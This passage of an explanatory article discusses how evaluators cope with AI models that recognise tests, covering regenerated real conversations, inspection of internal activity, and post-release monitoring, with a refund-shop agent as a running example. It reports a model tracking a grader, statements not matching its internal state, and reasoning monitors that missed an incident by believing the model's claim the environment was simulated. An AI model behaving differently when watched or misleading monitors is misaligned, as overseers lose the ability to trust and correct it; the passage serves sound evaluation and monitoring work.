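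One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI researchers have proposed removing the model's last reply from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one, which keeps the user's messages natural. Li and colleagues found a limit to this method when they used it to create samples of real use. Even after they regenerated the last nine messages, the scores still depended on which company's model had held the original conversation. Their finding concerns the measurement of awareness and does not show that models behave differently in tests of this kind.

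The method works better for testing conversation than for testing actions. A new reply to an old message harms nobody, but an agent that can spend money could make real payments unless it is tested in a safe environment. The refund shop could replay old messages in a copy of its order system with a dummy payment account. This would be much easier than copying the internet, because the agent uses only a few tools.

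Evaluators can also inspect the model's internal activity, much as the Baker Hughes engineers cut open the casing after their packer test to look for damage. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8 this way during training and found signs that the model was tracking a grader in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. If evaluators can find the internal pattern for "this is a test", they can suppress it and rerun the test to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

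The results can be hard to interpret, though. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's inspection only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which shops and outside laboratories do not have when they use a commercial model over the internet.

The third remedy, monitoring after release, avoids the need to imitate real use. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Monitoring can be a large job. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The second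 search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

A monitor's speed matters as well as its coverage. Anthropic tested its monitors on the records of three incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers built into one of its products would have blocked two of the three incidents. Separate monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

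The refund agent is easier to monitor because every mistake that costs money appears in the payment records. If the agent made improper payments in 0.8 percent of real conversations, the shop could expect about eight such conversations in the first thousand. The shop could start with a $20 refund limit, have staff check every payment, and raise the limit to $100 only if the results matched the laboratory's.
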